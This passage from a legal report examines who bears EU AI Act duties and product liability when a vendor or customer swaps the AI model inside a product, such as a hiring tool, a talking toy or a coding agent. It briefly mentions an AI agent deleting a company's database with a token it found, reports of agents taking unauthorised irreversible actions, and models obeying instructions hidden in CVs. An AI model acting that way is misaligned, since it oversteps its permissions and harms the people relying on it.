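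None of these duties requires a vendor to name the model, test a replacement or announce a swap. If the companies in the PocketOS case had been in the EU, these rules would not have required Cursor or PocketOS to test the model first.

A swap can matter even here if the old model provided a safeguard. If the old model marked its images as AI-generated and the new one does not, the vendor has to add the marks another way. The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 may matter more. They forbid companies to market a system without adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to obtain sexual images of real people who have not consented. A vendor that relied on one image model's refusals could break this rule by selling the product with a more permissive model. If the customer made the swap, the ban on use would apply to it only if it used the system to create such images.

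Talking toys are harder to classify. Under the amended Act, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for convenience or user assistance. The AI in a toy bear that tells a child where to find matches could be classified either way. Even if it counted as a safety component, the toy would be high-risk only if EU product law required an outside body to assess it.

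MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission had announced guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain. The Commission also planned separate guidelines on substantial modification. It published its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July 2026, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). The value chain guidelines had apparently not appeared by late November, when the Commission's page on Article 25 still didn't link to any. Vendors and customers therefore have no official answer yet on who is the provider when a customer connects its own model.

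## When replacing the model makes a new system in EU law

An employer that puts its own model into a purchased ranking tool remains a deployer unless the swap is a "substantial modification". A substantial modification means that a high-risk system needs a new assessment, and it can change which company has to carry that assessment out. The term has little bearing on an ordinary coding assistant, because the vendor never had to assess it against the high-risk rules, so there is no earlier assessment to compare the new model with.

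### The legal test

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the definition in point 23. The definition covers changes to a system already on the market or in service, and it has two steps.

The first step is to ask whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, which shows before sale whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If so, the change is not a substantial modification, however much it alters the system's behaviour.

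A change that the provider did not foresee is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, which include data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It is also substantial if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A model swap rarely changes a tool's intended purpose, since a tool that ranked applicants with model A still ranks applicants with model B. A vendor could argue otherwise, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the vendor specifies. If the instructions read "for use with model A only", using any other model would arguably take the tool outside its intended purpose. A court might find that argument artificial if people still use the tool for the same job.

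Whether a swap affects compliance is harder to judge. The definition requires only that compliance "is affected", not that it gets worse. Almost any new model changes accuracy a little and makes part of the technical documentation out of date, so a strict reader could treat almost every unforeseen swap as a substantial modification. *Recital 128* supports this reading. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example, and a new model usually alters a product's behaviour far more than that. But recitals only help to interpret the articles. On a more lenient reading of the definition, a swap would not count if the tool still met every requirement afterwards.

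The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which rewrote other parts of the Act in July, left this definition as it was.

### What follows from a substantial modification

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer continues to use it. An employer therefore can't avoid the assessment by keeping the modified tool in-house.

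For recruitment tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to certify products). That makes a new assessment cheaper. It also means that, unless an authority investigates, nobody outside the company reviews the provider's decision about whether a swap was substantial.

A vendor that makes the swap itself remains the provider and has to repeat the assessment. If a customer makes the swap and the system is still high-risk, the customer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). The vendor then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", in the words of the European Commission's text, but remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. The vendor must also give the new provider the help that Article 25(2) requires.

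### A vendor's swap as a test case

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, applies the test to a realistic example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A retailer buys a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

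Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its job openings, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same.

In another variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Even then, according to Schnurr, whether the modification is substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated and on whether an exception for systems that continue to learn applies.

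That exception, in Article 43(4), covers changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. It probably doesn't cover a swap, because Recital 128 describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas in a swap somebody replaces one model with another. The vendor would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned" instead.

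Schnurr proposes that official guidance treat compliance as affected when new functions create or increase risks, when the system performs its task significantly better or worse, or when qualities such as bias and robustness change significantly. Regulators could add numerical thresholds where feasible. These criteria are more lenient than the Act's wording, which does not include "significantly". The vendor's swap in the example would still meet these criteria if the first assessment had not foreseen it, because Schnurr stipulates that the swap significantly affects accuracy.

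The paper also sorts changes by the part of the system in which they occur. The right-hand column applies this to the ranking tool.

| Part of the system | Examples from Schnurr | A similar change in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, new types of input | The employer trains model B on its past hiring records |
| Rest of the software | New tools or data sources, revised system prompts | The vendor rewrites the prompt because B ignores part of it |
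| Safeguards | Different filters, guardrails or safety thresholds | B runs on the employer's servers, without a host's filter |
| Organisation | Changes to human oversight or to who monitors the system | The employer takes over monitoring from the vendor |

One swap can therefore change all four parts. The examples of changes to the model itself all involve altering an existing model rather than replacing it. But the list isn't meant to be complete, and Schnurr names a vendor's swap as one of the cases that guidance should settle.

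The paper belongs to a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these members bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft sells products whose models change often, so it would benefit if few changes counted as substantial. Schnurr recommends leaving routine updates outside the regime. But the paper suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would mean more work for companies like these.

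The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* gives no deadline. According to Schnurr, the AI Office was still developing them in June 2026. The Commission's page on the definition links to guidelines on what an AI system is, but to none on substantial modification.

Other official documents don't fill the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says the planned guidelines on Article 25 will include examples of when a customer becomes a provider. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises companies to anticipate how a high-risk system will evolve and notes that substantial modifications may require a new assessment, but doesn't explain which changes are substantial. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls for examples of changes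 that do and do not qualify as substantial.

### How many models to assess

Changes are judged against the first assessment, so its scope helps determine who has to do the work later. Schnurr calls setting that scope a strategic choice for providers.

A vendor can assess its tool with ten models, but it then has to show that the tool meets the requirements with each of them. If a customer switches between those models, the vendor remains the provider and the customer remains a deployer. This requires a lot of testing, and the vendor has to do more work on its list of models whenever a developer retires one.

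The vendor can instead assess the tool with only one model. If a customer then installs a different model and the change affects compliance, the customer becomes the provider and has to produce the new assessment. This saves the vendor money at the customer's expense. But the assessment doesn't cover the vendor's own model changes either, so a vendor that changes its default model every few months could need a new assessment each time. Assessing a single model mainly suits a vendor that rarely changes its own model and lets customers bring theirs.

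A third possibility is to assess the tool for any model that achieves specified results on specified tests. The Act doesn't state how precisely a provider has to foresee a change. The exception for learning systems requires the provider to determine changes in performance beforehand and document them, so a regulator might expect similar detail for a planned swap. An assessment that simply allowed "any model" would be hard to defend. The Act defines a conformity assessment as a process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements, and a vendor can't demonstrate that for a model it has neither tested nor set limits for.

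The single-model strategy has a weakness if the vendor also advertises that customers can choose their own model. Read literally, the definition depends only on what was foreseen in the assessment, so the vendor could benefit from leaving out a feature it built and promoted. An authority could reply that the assessment was incomplete, because the Commission advises providers to anticipate how high-risk systems will evolve. An incomplete assessment might put the vendor in breach of the Act, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the employer from becoming the provider.

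### The applicant-ranking tool in two versions

Suppose the vendor assessed the tool only with model A and did not foresee that the employer would replace A with its fine-tuned model B. B's bias against women affects compliance because the Act's data-governance rules require providers to look for bias and correct it. The swap is therefore a substantial modification, which makes the employer the provider of its copy of the tool.

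The employer now has the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment and registration in an EU database. An honest assessment would show that the tool fails with B. The employer would have to repair B, return to A or stop using the tool. Returning to A would presumably bring back the system that the vendor assessed, but Article 25 has no procedure for handing the provider's role back to the vendor.

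The employer may not find out in time that it has become the provider. On the lenient reading, whether it has become the provider depends on whether B affects compliance, which the employer can learn only by testing B. The obvious comparison would be with the vendor's bias tests on A, but Article 25(2) entitles the employer to those only if it is already the provider. The employer would need the tests to establish its right to them, so in practice it would have to ask for them in the purchase contract.

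The vendor may not find out either. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a customer that modifies a system to notify the original provider. If the employer doesn't test B and the vendor doesn't know it is in use, each may assume the other is still responsible for monitoring the tool.

If B had turned out to be as fair and accurate as A, the employer would have remained a deployer on the lenient reading, and the vendor would have been the provider of a tool running on a model it had never seen. On the strict reading, the employer would have become the provider however good B was, but it would have known this before the swap.

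In the second version, the vendor's assessment also covers customers' fine-tuned copies of B that pass the vendor's bias test before use. If the employer uses a copy that failed the test, the employer has gone beyond what the vendor foresaw, and the result is probably the same as in the first version.

If the copy passes the vendor's test but still ranks women lower because the test missed the problem, the vendor remains the provider and has to investigate and report the incident. The employer is a deployer that followed the instructions. It has no right to the vendor's technical documentation under Article 25(2), but it has less need for the documentation because the vendor is responsible for correcting the tool. The vendor has difficulty getting access to B because B runs on the employer's servers. A careful vendor would require access for testing in the contract before allowing customers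 to use their own models.

The second version is better for applicants because somebody tests B before it ranks anyone. It also costs the vendor more, and the Act does little to discourage the vendor from assessing only A and leaving the rest to its customers.

### Rules for other products that change

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law, which has long dealt with machines that owners rebuild. Schnurr compares the AI Act with three sets of guidance from that field.

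The Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide", a general guide to EU product rules, treats a modified product as new if three conditions hold: the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment; it introduces a different hazard or raises the level of risk; and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

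Under the Blue Guide, a swap to a safer model would usually not create a new product, because it neither raises the risk nor adds a new hazard. Under the strict reading of the AI Act, the same swap could require a new assessment, which could give vendors a reason to keep a faulty model. The Blue Guide's approach therefore seems better suited to AI models. The Commission could justify following it because Recital 128 of the AI Act refers to the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in product law.

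The Blue Guide also allows a manufacturer to reuse earlier tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. A vendor that replaced model A with model B would not have to repeat its check of who can log in to the tool. It would have to be more careful about reusing other tests, because a new model can change accuracy, bias and how the tool follows instructions all at once.

EU guidance on medical devices is useful mainly for its format, which combines examples of significant and non-significant software changes with a flowchart for telling them apart. Its answers can't simply be copied, because it covers devices certified under older directives whose manufacturers want to keep those certificates for a transitional period. But a flowchart would help an employer's HR department more than a definition with undefined terms.

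The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, has the closest definition. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the purpose the manufacturer assessed. Under the draft guidance, as Schnurr describes it, a software update is substantial if it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood or impact of known attacks.

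The Commission published the final guidance, which is not binding, on 27 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance covers substantial modification, among other subjects, and contains 67 practical examples.

The draft's factors are simple to apply when attackers can manipulate the new model more easily than the old one. If model B follows instructions hidden in a CV more often than model A did, a known attack has become more likely. The same method could work for bias, by listing the known risks and checking whether the new model makes any of them more likely or more harmful. Schnurr warns against copying the thresholds themselves, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only security.

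Under the July amendment, if a high-risk AI system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies certain conditions in it, the system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A vendor that replaced the model might therefore first have to consider whether the product still meets those conditions. A coding assistant sold as installable software could be subject to the Cyber Resilience Act even though it isn't a high-risk AI system.

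### New versions, routing and connected systems

A vendor can easily foresee that its model's developer will release a new version, but not how that version will behave. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. A plan that permits "later versions of the same model" is therefore weak evidence that the tool will still comply. The evidence is stronger if the plan also requires those versions to pass the original tests.

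Small updates can also add up. Suppose guidance allowed an update to widen the gap between the tool's shortlisting rates for men and women by up to 2 percentage points. Five updates that each added 1.5 points would all be acceptable, but together they would widen the gap by 7.5 points. Schnurr's periodic check is meant to catch this. A simpler safeguard would be to compare each update with the version the vendor first assessed, not the previous one.

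Systems marketed before the high-risk rules apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. If replacing the model counts as such a change, the whole product comes under those rules for the first time. That would give the vendor of an old ranking tool a reason to keep an outdated model.

Automatic routing is difficult to assess with a test based on changes to the system. If the vendor assessed all the models and the way the software chooses among them, routing is part of the system's normal operation, and a modification occurs only when the vendor adds a model or alters the rules for choosing. But for a tool that ranks job applicants, the vendor would have to test the models and routing together, not just each model separately. If the software sent short CVs to one model and long CVs to another, applicants for the same job would receive scores from two models that might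 grade differently.

Vendors also use routing to test a new model, by sending it a random group of users and comparing the results. Schnurr explains that this could count either as research or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions under a separate procedure that requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that secretly ranked half of an employer's real applicants with model B would have trouble relying on either the exemption or this procedure.

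A system's behaviour can also change when another system that supplies its input changes. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its model on more recent data, as planned in its assessment, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system was validated with the old estimates and may now perform worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, because the first vendor's change was planned and the alarm system has not changed, but patients may be at greater risk.

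The same could happen in recruitment if one product summarised CVs and another ranked the summaries. A new model in the first product might leave out career breaks that the old one mentioned, and the rankings would shift. If the vendor of the ranking tool had bought the summarising product as a component, Article 25(4) would require a written agreement between the two vendors, which could include a duty to announce model changes. If the employer had connected the two products itself, the vendors might have no contract with each other, and the employer would probably learn of the change only from the rankings.

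## Who pays when a replaced model causes harm

The AI Act lets authorities fine a company that skips a required assessment, but it does not compensate people harmed by the untested model. They have to claim under liability law, mainly through fault-based liability or strict product liability.

### Fault and defect

Under fault liability, which English-speaking lawyers call negligence, the injured person must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. What counts as reasonable depends on which dangers the company could foresee and what it could have done about them. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer then pays even if it tested the product thoroughly.

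When liability depends on fault, a model swap gives every company an excuse, because some know the product and others know the new model. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the same split along the whole AI supply chain, where developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, and users know how they use the models but may never hear about the failures. Reed and colleagues doubt that human foresight can remain the basis for holding companies responsible as AI becomes more autonomous.

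*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view. Courts ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. The paper argues that because reports of agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions are public, a company that deploys an agent can't defend itself by calling the agent unpredictable. The paper also promotes a registration scheme for AI agents that its authors designed, which would be more attractive if deployers faced heavy liability. But the argument applies well to model swaps. Published tests show that models differ in what they refuse and how often they guess, so a customer that changed models without testing could hardly claim that a difference in behaviour was unforeseeable.

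A vendor's warning about a model can count against both the vendor and the customer. When GitHub tells customers that Kimi K2.7 Code may be less aligned than its other models, a customer that enables the model without evaluating it looks careless. The same warning is evidence that GitHub knew about the risk when it offered the model.

Companies have had little success in blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. That ruling could help a rejected applicant sue the vendor of a ranking tool as well as the employer. But if the employer had installed its own model in the tool, the vendor would argue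 that the employer's model did the screening, and that argument is untested.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products marketed or first put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the new directive nor the old one. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

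Member states have until 9 December to turn the directive into national law, and may make its rules stricter or more lenient only where it allows. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law. No court has applied the new rules yet, so the discussion of model swaps below is an interpretation of the text.

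The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. This comes partly from the recitals, which also treat the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't mention general-purpose models, but its definition of a component covers intangible items and any digital service without which the product would lose one of its functions. A model would therefore probably count as a component whether the customer downloads it or reaches it over the internet.

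A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effects of other products likely to be used with it. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a vendor that switches to a safer model isn't admitting that the old one was defective.

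Products marketed before the start date stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a model swap could bring an older product under the new law, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. When the change is made through software, the product counts as new from the moment of the change. A toy sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules in 2027 if its maker installed a much riskier model.

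### Whether the vendor controls the model

A vendor must pay for damage caused by another company's defective model if the model became part of the product within the vendor's "control". The vendor has control when it connects or supplies the model, or "authorises or consents to" someone else doing so.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer consents if it presents another company's component as part of its own product. It does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting a component. In one example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the manufacturers of both the television and the app are liable.

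| Arrangement | Is the model within the vendor's control? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model menu | Almost certainly | The vendor supplies the model or presents it as part of the product |
| Bring your own key | Uncertain | A connection alone is not consent, but advertising the product with a particular model may be |
| Bring your own model | Probably not, unless the vendor approves the model | The vendor only makes the connection possible |
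| Change by the vendor | Yes | The vendor makes the change itself |

Bring-your-own-key products are the hardest case. A vendor that advertises a "Claude-powered assistant" and then asks the customer for a key resembles the television manufacturer. A vendor that instead publishes a list of compatible models can argue that it only recommended brands. The customer might answer that the product does nothing without a model, so the vendor must have consented to one. This is reasonable, but necessity is not part of the directive's test.

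Under the definition, a manufacturer also has control if it can supply software updates, as nearly every software vendor can. If this clause covered every model that a customer connects, the recital on consent would have almost no effect for software, so a court is more likely to apply the clause only to software that the vendor itself can update.

The test discourages vendors from checking their customers' models. If a vendor checks a customer's fine-tuned model and approves it, the approval looks like authorisation, and the vendor may be liable for the model's defects. A vendor that provides a connection without checking the model has a better chance of avoiding liability.

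The vendor can still be liable for its own part of the product. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, so a product that lets any connected model make payments without approval might be defective, whichever model the customer chose.

### When the customer becomes the manufacturer

Under the directive, a company takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The directive takes its definition of substantial modification from the relevant product-safety law. If courts use the AI Act's definition for high-risk systems, the Act's vague test of whether a change affects compliance will determine both who pays and who has to repeat the assessment.

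Where safety law sets no threshold, the directive sets its own. It closely follows the Blue Guide's test, under which a change must be unforeseen and must also alter the hazard or raise the risk. A customer that switched an office agent to a model far easier to hijack would probably meet this threshold.

These rules cover only commercial activity, so a parent who selects a different model for a toy at home can't become its manufacturer.

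A customer that becomes the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works better for a rebuilt machine than for a model swap. If the product leaked data through its login page, the customer could show that the model was not involved. But if an agent misused a tool that the vendor had connected badly, both the new model and the old connection would have contributed to the harm.

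The original vendor can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it marketed the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control. A vendor that replaced the model, rather than the customer, therefore can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when sold.

### Proving what went wrong

An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile a new document from its records. The court must limit disclosure to what is proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective.

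The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. After a swap, the useful logs may belong to a model host that the claimant has not sued. A vendor that never kept logs has none to disclose. Under the recitals, their absence leads to a presumption of defect only if the law required the product to keep them.

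Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes it too hard for the claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm, showing that the defect or link is likely can be enough. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by rerunning the same conversation with the old and new models.

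When the model is within the vendor's control, the claimant can treat the product as a whole and leave the companies to argue over whether the prompt or the model was at fault. The claimant can recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek a share from the others under national law. When the model is outside the vendor's control, the claimant must first find out whether the vendor's software or the model caused the harm. A court could presume a defect in either, but the directive has no rule for choosing between them.

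Model developers can use the defence available to component makers, who are not liable if a defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. The directive does not cover developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer alone is liable for it. It is uncertain whether a company acts commercially when it gives away a model's weights partly to promote its paid services.

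Contracts can't reduce what an injured person receives. For example, GitLab's $1,000 liability limit for customers' own models could not bind someone with a valid claim under the directive. Companies can still agree by contract who reimburses whom.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Property is excluded if the owner uses it only for work, and data is excluded if it is used for work at all. If an agent wrecked a laptop that a freelancer used for both work and family photographs, the freelancer could claim for the laptop, but not for personal files that were also used for work.

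The directive doesn't allow claims for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. The applicant whom model B ranked too low would therefore get nothing under it, even if she could prove the bias. She would have to rely on equality law or another national rule, which the directive leaves in place.

### American law on components and parts added later

American product liability is mostly state law. Courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential but non-binding summary of case law. Under Section 5, a component supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building a sound component into the product's design and the combination made the product defective.

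A developer that sells general access to a model would usually have little to do with a particular product's design, so under this rule the claimant would usually have to show that the model itself was defective. This is difficult for a general-purpose model because whether an output is dangerous can depend on the product. An explanation of how to light a match, for example, is unremarkable in a chatbot for adults but dangerous in a toy.

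For a vendor that sells a product without a model, the question is instead whether it must warn about a part that someone else will add. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) dealt with pumps, blowers and turbines on three Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended, but the manufacturers delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment manufacturers, partly because the asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt.

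The court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn about a part it did not supply if its product requires that part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. The court rejected a broader duty to warn about every part that manufacturers could foresee someone adding, since this would burden them and flood users with warnings. It also rejected the narrower "bare-metal defence", under which a manufacturer is never liable for parts it did not supply.

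A product that can't work without a model seems to meet the requirement that the product need the part, because the court included products that would be "useless without the part". The court also included products sold with a part that the manufacturer knows will need replacing with a similar one. That description fits software that a vendor ships with model A, knowing that A's developer will eventually retire it.

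The vendor would reply that its product doesn't require this particular model. Justice Gorsuch similarly asked in dissent what happens if a safer substitute for the required part exists. The answer may depend on whether all models share the danger. Every current language model sometimes makes things up and can follow instructions planted in its input, so it could be reasonable to require a vendor to warn about these risks whichever model the customer picks. If only model B has a particular fault, the claim that the product required something dangerous is weak.

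The condition about knowledge would protect a vendor that doesn't learn which model a self-hosted customer runs, at least for faults peculiar to that model, but not a vendor that had tested the model and seen the problem. The condition about users is easier to meet when the product is a child's toy than when the customer is a company that fine-tuned the model itself. But in *DeVries* the Navy bought the equipment and the users were the sailors, so warning a customer's IT department might not be enough if the employees who use the product never hear of the risk.

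A footnote in the dissent discusses replacement parts, which are even closer to a model swap. A manufacturer that sold a dangerous product might remain responsible after someone replaced a worn-out part with an equally dangerous one, because the replacement only continued the original problem, but it might not be responsible if the danger came from the new part itself. On this reasoning, a vendor whose tool gave dangerous medical advice with model A couldn't blame the customer for choosing model B if it had the same fault, but could if the fault was new.

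The court limited its rule to maritime law, where judges traditionally give sailors special protection. On land, by contrast, the Restatement generally requires a supplier to warn only about the risks of its own product, not those of the systems it becomes part of, according to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*. States also disagree. The highest courts of New York and Maryland had already adopted rules like the one in *DeVries*, whereas California's Supreme Court saw no benefit to consumers in making manufacturers warn about products they do not design, make or sell. The vendor of a model-agnostic product could therefore owe a warning in one state and none in another. Even where the vendor has a duty to warn, that duty would not oblige it to test the customer's model or block a bad one.

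### The claims against Google in Garcia

The closest American ruling on suppliers of AI components is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the app. Two former Google engineers had founded the company, and Garcia also sued Google, both as a component supplier and for aiding and abetting the company.

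Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary parts and that Google had not substantially participated in building any into the app. The court agreed that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But she also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing hardware. The court found these allegations enough for the component claim to proceed.

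The court also allowed the aiding-and-abetting claim. Google's internal research had allegedly revealed dangers in its own earlier model, and Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies rather than offering them to everyone on the same terms.

The court also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not about "ideas or expressions" within it (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The EU's recitals draw a similar line by excluding information from the definition of a product. Both distinctions are hard to apply to a chatbot because the harm comes from its words, and claimants will try to trace those words to a design choice such as a missing filter.

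None of this established that Google was liable, because at that stage a court has to take the claimant's allegations as true. In July 2025 the judge refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen proceedings. The agreement in principle covered several suits over harm to teenagers (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026), so it ended more than one chance of a ruling.

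The order suggests that, when a model is swapped, it matters how closely the supplier worked with the product's vendor. A developer that sells the same access to anyone with a credit card, or a host that rents out ordinary servers, looks less involved than Google allegedly was. A developer whose engineers help a vendor fit a model into a product looks more involved, though the court contrasted Google with a car-seat maker that had not participated enough despite designing its seats with the carmaker. The order doesn't settle the position of open-weight models. Published weights are arguably part of the product that runs them, not just similar technology.

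### Later cases and proposed laws

Courts have considered more AI claims in 2026, but few involve a separate product vendor. In February a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In March a jury found against Meta over the design of its algorithm. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes the verdict as a turning point because the jury applied product-liability reasoning to software design. In November California sued OpenAI over its safeguards during the development and testing of its models. In each case, the defendant ran the product or system it had built,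 so it could not blame a customer for choosing the wrong model.

Congress may change the rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An injured third party would then not have to prove that the model was a defective component. But if the customer had swapped in a model it had fine-tuned, a court would have to decide who counts as that model's developer.

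### The two systems applied to Kumma and PocketOS

PIRG's researchers recorded what the Kumma bear said, not injuries to children. Suppose that a child in the EU was burned while following the bear's instructions for lighting a match, and that the bear went on sale after the new directive took effect. The directive covers this type of damage. FoloToy chose the default model and offered the alternatives, so GPT-4o and Mistral Large would both be within its control. Because FoloToy is in Singapore, the family could also sue the company that imported the toy into the EU.

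FoloToy might argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product. The family could answer that the defect was the lack of effective safeguards in a toy for children. The family's argument seems stronger, because courts must consider the needs of the intended users. A claim against Mistral or OpenAI would be harder, since either could blame FoloToy for putting a general-purpose model into a teddy bear.

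It should not matter that a parent selected the model. The directive allows a court to reduce compensation for the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible, and a child is not responsible for a parent. To claim compensation for sexual conversations, the family would need evidence of medically recognised psychological harm as well as proof of what the bear said.

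In the United States, the family could sue FoloToy for selling a defective toy without relying on *DeVries*, because FoloToy supplied the models itself. The *DeVries* conditions would matter if the bear came without a model and parents had to connect one. In a state that follows the rule, all three would probably be met, because the bear would be useless without a model, FoloToy has known since PIRG's first report how badly such models can behave, and a small child can't be expected to realise the danger. The developers would most likely rely on section 5, and a standard developer account is much weaker evidence of participation than the relationship alleged in *Garcia*.

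PocketOS would have no claim under the EU directive because it is a company and used the deleted database for business. An individual whose private files had been deleted might have a claim, but not if the host restored them free of charge, because under the recitals there is then no material loss. US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, although states differ on the exceptions and a company could argue that deleted data is damaged property.

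For PocketOS, the outcome would therefore depend mainly on its contracts with Cursor and Railway. The car rental firms that lost their bookings had contracts with PocketOS, which had picked the model and left the token where the agent could find it. Depending on the terms, the firms might recover their losses from PocketOS without proving the model was defective, and PocketOS would then have to seek the money from its suppliers.

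## Tests, records and limits that keep a model change traceable

A company that wants a supplier to pay for a bad model swap has to show which model was running, who approved it and how it performed in tests. Somebody has to collect most of this evidence before anything goes wrong, because the old model may be unavailable by the time of a dispute.

### From request to retirement

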